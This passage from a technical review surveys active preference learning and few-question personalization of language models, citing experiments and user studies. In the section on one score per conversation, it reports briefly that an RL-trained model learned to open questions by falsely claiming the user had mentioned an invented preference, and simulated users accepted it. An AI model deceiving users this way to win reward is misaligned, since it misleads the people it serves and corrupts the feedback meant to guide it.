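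Their experiments don't test either explanation, because all four models had strong pretraining and all the responses came from the current policy. Both were also true of the DeepMind experiment, where choosing uncertain pairs still saved labels, so these two features can't be enough to make selection useless.

Choosing the questions might also do no better than random because the responses are too similar. If a policy writes several versions of one answer, no pair is much more informative than another. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, avoided this by collecting responses from 30 language models in 12 families. They matched or beat the results of methods that choose pairs by a fixed recipe, sometimes with one-sixth as much labelled data. Two of their rules choose pairs with a large difference in quality, as Muldrew and colleagues' rule does, but they estimate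 this difference with a separate reward model and allow for its uncertainty.

Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and that their prompts didn't cover areas such as programming or long reasoning.

Gleave and Irving had already reported a negative result. They used a reward model to select 4,096 real human choices between summaries, each time from 16 random candidates. They tried three rules: choosing the least certain prediction, the pair on which an ensemble disagreed most, and a form of Thompson sampling. None did significantly better than random selection over five runs.

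Their follow-up experiment suggests why. They trained an ensemble on labels from a known source to compare its disagreement with its errors. The correlation was at most 0.36. Every member began as a copy of the same pretrained model, so the members tended to make the same mistakes, and they can't disagree about a mistake they all share. Choosing the pairs with the least certain predictions has another weakness. A prediction near 50% may mean that the model needs more data, but it may also mean that people disagree about the pair, which more labels won't change.

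### Gains with a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues got better results from the margin rule in 2024, with older and smaller models of about 800 million parameters. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. In each round, the system wrote a pair of responses to each of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, requested labels for the best 128 pairs, and retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far. These are the average win rates over nine runs:

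| Labels | Film reviews, random | Film reviews, largest margins | Labels | Summaries, random | Summaries, largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 128 | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 384 | 55% | 58% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | 512 | 56% | 60% |

On film reviews, 256 selected labels gave a win rate of 82%. Random selection would have needed about 450 labels to reach the same rate, based on linear interpolation between the measured points. Muldrew and colleagues checked the selected pairs and found, as they had hoped, many that the policy had ranked confidently but wrongly.

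The rule can't help with the first batch. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so s is zero for every response and all the margins are equal. Someone who can collect only 128 labels would gain nothing from the rule.

Adding the entropy stage that Oh and colleagues used made little consistent difference, and Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the margins alone. In a short online test on film reviews, where they didn't retrain from the start each time, the margin rule again beat random selection over three runs. So online training doesn't by itself remove the benefit of the margin rule.

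### Uncertainty in the last layer

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a separate reward model and measures uncertainty only in its last layer, which has about 512 weights. It uses the *Laplace approximation*, which doesn't require an ensemble. This method first fits the weights as usual, then measures how sharply the loss rises when they change. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the answers so far provide little information about that weight, so its uncertainty is high.

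To build a query, the system draws one plausible set of weights and takes the response that scores highest under those weights. It pairs this with another strong response, the response whose chance of losing is most uncertain, or a compromise between the two. After 1,400 simulated answers, the reward model ranked 59.7% of new pairs correctly, compared with 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs.

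With 3,500 answers the gap widened, to 63.5% against 54.9% for random questions, but this is much weaker evidence. It comes from one run, and 63.5% was the best of five settings. The random baseline also did worse than it had with 1,400 answers, which suggests a lot of noise. The best setting ignored uncertainty when choosing the rival, so better uncertainty estimates may not explain the gain. Cercola and colleagues used a language model with only 70 million parameters, and they measured the reward model's accuracy but not whether a policy trained with that reward model improved.

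*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proposes a rule that is nearly the opposite of choosing large margins. It estimates a confidence interval for the difference in reward between two responses and asks about the pair with the highest value of

width on each side − |estimated difference|

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 1. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the better response is already clear. The second runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so either response could be better. The pairs score −1 and 0.8, so the rule selects the second. Das and colleagues' algorithm, which uses only the uncertainty, would select the first.

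In one theoretical example, each of d pairs tests a different feature, and every preference is strong except one, which has strength ε. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because the algorithm keeps querying pairs it could already rank. The new rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, uncertainty alone takes 10,000 labels and the new rule takes 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

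The rule produced a more accurate reward model than random selection and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. This test used real comparisons from the same Anthropic collection that Oh and colleagues used for harmlessness and helpfulness. The rule's reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not train a policy. Accuracy may also overstate the benefit, because the rule concentrates its queries on close pairs, and a policy loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses.

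### Choosing prompts with an existing reward model

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, the language model writes five responses, and a reward model predicts the chance that each response would beat each of the others. The *preference variance* is the variance of these predictions. It is about 0.0025 if the predicted chances are about 55% and 45% for every pair, and about 0.16 if they are about 90% and 10%. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because all the responses are much the same.

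Guo and colleagues prove that the average DPO update for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Multiplying the variance by 64 therefore raises the limit on the update only fourfold. Low variance rules out a large update, but because the bound is only an upper limit, a prompt with high variance can still produce a small one.

They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the half of each data set with the highest variance, and compared them with models trained on a random half. Across two data sets and three scores, the models trained on the high-variance half did better in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were at most 3.4 points, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gap. But the twelve comparisons aren't independent, because they involve only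 four pairs of trained models.

In Guo and colleagues' most striking result, training on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0%, while training on all of them never got above 36.5%. But they didn't train on a random 10% for comparison, so this doesn't show how much the selection contributed. They also describe the labels as human, though a language model produced them.

A larger problem when labels are few is that the method starts with a reward model already trained on a great many comparisons. It can help a team that uses someone else's reward model for general preferences and wants to make good use of its own labels, but it helps less if the team's users want something that no existing reward model captures.

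Guo and colleagues also compared preference variance with choosing the prompts that had the largest gap in reward between two responses. Preference variance gave win rates 1 to 2 points higher in all six tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that a pair with a large gap can still have little value, because the policy may already rank it correctly. They instead estimate how much a pair would change the current policy, and they choose prompts before generating most of the responses. This cut total computation to about a third without making the results worse, so selection doesn't have to be as slow as it was for Oh and colleagues.

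### What could explain the disagreement

| Work | Labels | What guides the choice | What improved, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | About 10,000 | The policy's own entropy and margins | Nothing consistently |
| Gleave and Irving | 4,096 | A reward model or an ensemble of them | Nothing significant |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 128 to 768 | The policy's own margins | Win rate, by up to 6 points |
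| Cercola and colleagues | 1,400 | Uncertainty in a reward model's last layer | Reward model accuracy, by 3.6 points |
| Guo and colleagues | Half of each data set | An existing reward model | Benchmark scores, by up to 3.4 points |

Gleave and Irving used a separate reward model and found no gain, so a separate reward model isn't enough to produce one. How researchers measure uncertainty may matter more. Gleave and Irving retrained whole networks that began as copies of each other. Cercola and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and *Towards Optimality* all measure uncertainty in a small part at the top of the network, as the DeepMind algorithm does, and all report gains. Oh and colleagues' rule uses entropy, which doesn't measure uncertainty about people's preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, and it will still have high entropy after a million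 comparisons.

The number of prompts to choose from also differed. Muldrew and colleagues labelled one prompt in every 16 or 31 that they considered. If Oh and colleagues did use about 10,000 labels, they had only about as many prompts as labels, so a run could skip few prompts without repeating others. Even a good rule for choosing prompts could then have helped only a little.

The size of the label budget may matter most for anyone with few labels. On film reviews, the advantage of Muldrew and colleagues' method over random selection shrank from 6 points with 256 labels to 2 points with 768. Oh and colleagues report results at the end of much longer runs, when any early advantage could have disappeared. Their experiment is good evidence against using this rule for 10,000 labels, but it provides little evidence about the first few hundred.

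## Learning one user's preferences from a few questions

One person trying out a new assistant won't answer even a few hundred questions. A physical therapist and a patient might both ask how to treat lower back pain and need very different replies, but neither is likely to start by explaining their background. Having no record of the user is called *cold start*. In that situation, the assistant has to ask a few questions or guess.

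An assistant can learn much more from a few answers if preferences tend to occur together. Suppose it can adjust its replies in eight ways, such as using technical terms, humour or worked examples, and each user either wants or doesn't want each one. If the eight preferences are independent and evenly split, there are 256 equally likely combinations, and the assistant needs eight yes/no questions. But if people come in eight equally likely types, each with a fixed set of preferences, three questions that each halve the remaining types are enough, and the assistant can infer the other five preferences. The same halving is why ten answers were enough for 1,000 policies.

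### A belief about the new user

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learn these patterns from other users. Their method, CAPE, doesn't ask people to compare two replies. It asks for a rating from 1 to 5 on a named criterion, such as storytelling or formal definitions, and the user can also express no preference. It works like this:

1. Before meeting the user, CAPE fits a small regression for each criterion to other people's complete profiles. The regression predicts a person's rating on that criterion from their ratings on the others.
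2. For a new user, it works out which question should tell it most and asks that one.
3. It uses the answer to update its predictions for all the remaining criteria, then chooses the next question.
4. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the reply.

One of its rules for choosing a question is

value of asking about c = Σ (variance of the prediction now − expected variance after the answer)

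where the sum runs over the other criteria. Suppose asking about formality should cut the variance for three other criteria from 1 to 0.6, while asking about humour should cut it for one criterion from 1 to 0.2. The values are 1.2 and 0.8, so CAPE asks about formality. A simpler rule asks about whichever criterion has the least certain prediction.

In an example from the paper, CAPE first asks two users about conversational tone. It then asks the user who answers 5 about humour and the user who answers 1 about formal definitions.

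### What five questions added

The experiments covered medicine, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. Each domain had 100 problems with 50 simulated users per problem, and Bose and colleagues kept a fifth of the problems for testing. CAPE chose among 15 criteria per problem, of which a typical user cared about only two to four. A language model played the users, answering briefly and volunteering nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote the replies and also judged how well they suited each user. On the scale below, 0 is a reply written with no information about preferences and 100 is a reply written with the user's full profile:

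| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| CollabLLM, trained for conversation in general | 5 | 20 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Writing for the average user achieves most of the score without asking any questions. The five questions add only 4 to 6 points, and reinforcement learning scored lower than asking nothing in three of the four domains.

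The choice of questions mattered little. Asking five random questions scored about 0.01 points lower on the judge's five-point scale than using the best selection rule, which is no more than the variation between runs. By another measure, five chosen questions worked as well as six random ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned links between criteria, asking more questions barely improved on using the average user's profile. Most of CAPE's gain therefore comes from inferring the answers to questions it doesn't ask.

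### One score per conversation

The reinforcement learning baseline was a language model with 8 billion parameters, while CAPE's regressions have about 12,000 in total. Bose and colleagues attribute the result to differences in the feedback each method learns from. The language model asked five questions and then received one score for the final reply, with no indication of which questions had helped. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), and a sixth question multiplies that by 15.

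A belief model learns from every answer, because each one is a direct example of what a person wants and which other preferences go with it. For a model with user types, Bose and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of criteria roughly quadruples the number of answers needed for training, and that this number doesn't depend on how many questions the new user will face.

The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size, because it assumes a learner must learn the value of each sequence separately, while a neural network can generalise from one sequence to similar ones. The experiments still show the predicted failure. In mathematics, the trained model asked every user the same questions. In one medical case, eight users with entirely different preferences got the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about.

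Another training run used simulated users who elaborated on their answers. The model learned to open its questions with "You mentioned" followed by a preference it had invented, and the simulated users accepted it.

A fairer test would keep CAPE's belief model and use reinforcement learning only to plan the questions, with a score after every answer. Bose and colleagues propose this but haven't tried it. They also report that the baseline needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE in mathematics and 7 times as many in medicine. In the other two domains, the baseline did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. The average user's profile also beat the baseline in those two domains, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

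CAPE's ability to ask a user fewer questions also depends on other people having already answered many. Each domain had about 4,000 training profiles. Simulated users can supply these cheaply, but a company would have to pay real people for them.

### Users who fit no type

If a user's preferences match none of the eight types, the assistant will still assign the user to one after three questions, because every combination of answers belongs to some type. It then fills in the other five preferences with complete confidence. If those five are unrelated to the first three, about half of its guesses will be wrong.

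Allowing for such users in advance doesn't help by itself. Suppose the designer assumes a 10% chance that a user fits no type and has eight random preferences. After three answers, the chance is still 10%, because users who fit a type and users who don't are equally likely to give any particular set of three answers.

A fourth question about something the type already predicts would help. If the prediction is wrong, and people don't make mistakes, the user fits no type. If it is right, the chance falls to

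0.1 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 5%

But a rule that selects questions using only the eight types would never select this one, because the answer is already known if those types are the only possibilities. A designer has to use one of only five questions to check that assumption.

The main version of CAPE uses regressions instead of types, so its mistakes should be less abrupt. But its formula for uncertainty has no term for how badly it has predicted this user's earlier answers, so its predictions will still be fairly confident for someone who keeps giving surprising answers. The published scores are averages over users, so they don't show how often this happens. Bose and colleagues warn about relying too much on inferred preferences, and recommend that systems tell users what they have inferred and let users correct it.

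### Starting from related tasks

The head start can also come from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons from ten robot tasks and then adapted it to new ones. They used *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss at the weights ψ themselves. Their method minimises the loss after one small update for each task:

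Σ loss on task i at (ψ − α × gradient of the loss on task i)

where α is the size of the update. The resulting weights may not be the best for any one task, but a few answers can quickly move them to a good place.

On six new tasks from Meta-World, the researchers used one-twentieth as many queries as the largest PEBBLE experiments. The robot reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. But the hardest tasks still required 2,500 answers, down from 50,000, which is too many for one person to give, even a patient one.

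Hejna and Sadigh also tested easier tasks with human answers. They chose queries by ensemble disagreement, but the two clips in a query often looked identical to people, so they had to let people skip pairs and had to add more randomly chosen ones.

One of these tasks also showed that earlier experience can mislead. The pretrained reward model rewarded the robot for grasping a door's handle before closing it, but slamming the arm into the door also worked. PEBBLE, which had no pretrained reward model, made real progress on that task. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

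Later work treats each user as a task. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) put a user's earlier choices into a language model's prompt and trained the model, on more than a million synthetic preferences, to predict that user's next choice. When the model wrote reviews for simulated users, its win rate over an unpersonalised model was 78% with four example choices and 80% with eight. Without this training, a model given the same examples had win rates of 67% and 69%. Training the model to describe the user before writing raised the eight-example win rate to 92%.

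Singh and colleagues also regenerated their synthetic data when users disagreed with each other too much. This makes it easier to use one user's preferences to learn about another's, but it probably also removes some of the unusual users whose preferences such a system is most likely to get wrong.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead assume that everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same few ingredients:

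reward for user i = λ₁ × φ₁ + λ₂ × φ₂ + …

The functions φ score a reply on qualities such as formality or brevity, and the method learns them from many users' comparisons. For a new user, it only has to find the weights λ. In one data set, using more than six functions helped little. With simulated users, the win rate over the original model's replies was 77% after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

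Here, 15 comparisons chosen by uncertainty did as well as more than 40 random ones. Choosing the questions mattered more than it did in CAPE, possibly because every CAPE question directly measures one criterion, while two randomly chosen replies may hardly differ in the qualities the system still needs to learn about.

Both methods did worse with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers for 15 comparisons each and tested the personalised replies on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In a study of 50 people, Singh and colleagues' model won 68% of comparisons with the unpersonalised model, down from 83% with simulated users on the same kind of questions. CAPE's results would probably also fall with real users, who can be inconsistent or change their minds.

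An assistant that has learned what other people care about still needs to ask each user what they want. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people often cared about the same things, such as how much detail a response gave, but some wanted more and others wanted less. They preferred a personalised assistant's response in 62% of comparisons.

### Answers that give reasons

A comparison shows which option somebody prefers but not why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also ask for the reason. In their main task, people compare mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and weight. They say which mushroom is better, which value of each feature is better, and which features mattered to the choice.

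The method treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant. If someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy brown one because of its colour, they should also prefer a heavy green one to a light brown one. The method adds this swapped pair to the training data with the same answer. When only one of six features matters and the mushrooms differ on all of them, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such swaps, so one answer becomes 32 training examples.

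In tests with simulated answers, the method produced an accurate reward model after fewer comparisons than ordinary queries did. The advantage was clearest when only one feature mattered. Feature ratings and swapped pairs each helped on their own, especially when there were few examples. The method also worked better than plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's own descriptions.

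However, people may care about features they don't mention, because they tend to mention what decided the particular choice. In the example of the robot judged on speed and smoothness, someone who preferred (3, 1) to (2, 2) might mention only speed, and the model would then learn from the swapped pair that smoothness is worth nothing. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values in the pair the person saw, instead of assuming that the feature never matters.

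They also tested the method on 36 people, who answered 30 queries each. The reward models again learned faster from the richer answers, and people who gave reasons didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only chose a mushroom. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in either. The participants were also following a scoring rule they had been given, which is easier to explain than one's own taste.

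### How many questions people will accept

How many queries people will answer depends on how hard the questions are. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared 40 pairs of vibrations in about 13 minutes, reported little effort and rated their satisfaction at 6.5 out of 7. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people for much harder choices. Those who finished needed between 17 and 74 queries, while those who gave up stopped after 8.3 on average. The researchers excluded the dropouts, so the results describe only the more patient users.

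Asking too few questions can also annoy people. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with coding agents. When the agent had been trained to ask questions, they rated the number it asked "about right" in 79% of cases. They often complained that other agents asked too few, but the trained agent's extra questions also felt like more work.

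Timing matters too, since people may leave before they see a benefit. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) asked 75 people to rate a writing assistant every three turns. A model trained to help them work out what they wanted scored higher by the third turn. At the end, 84% of its users rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, against 80% for the untrained model, a difference of one person if the study's three groups were equal in size.

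Few studies vary the number of questions directly. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested real users after 5 and 10 questions about food and after 10 and 20 about images, and found that the improvements from its simulations held for them too. It measured which results people preferred, but not how satisfied they were with answering the questions.

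The clearest evidence on satisfaction comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Those who answered two questions per task reported an average satisfaction of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who answered none, and felt better understood. Some of this gain must come from better replies, since the assistant followed the first group's stated preferences but chose at random for the second.

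The questions also made people less careful. Two of every three replies broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by recommending a smart lock that would arrive a week after the deadline. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading a reply and accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged. People who had not answered questions spent 81 seconds and accepted 39%.

This is a particular problem when the assistant has misread a user, because only that user can notice. Zheng and colleagues didn't test misread preferences, but their participants were more likely to accept a reply containing a mistake when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%).
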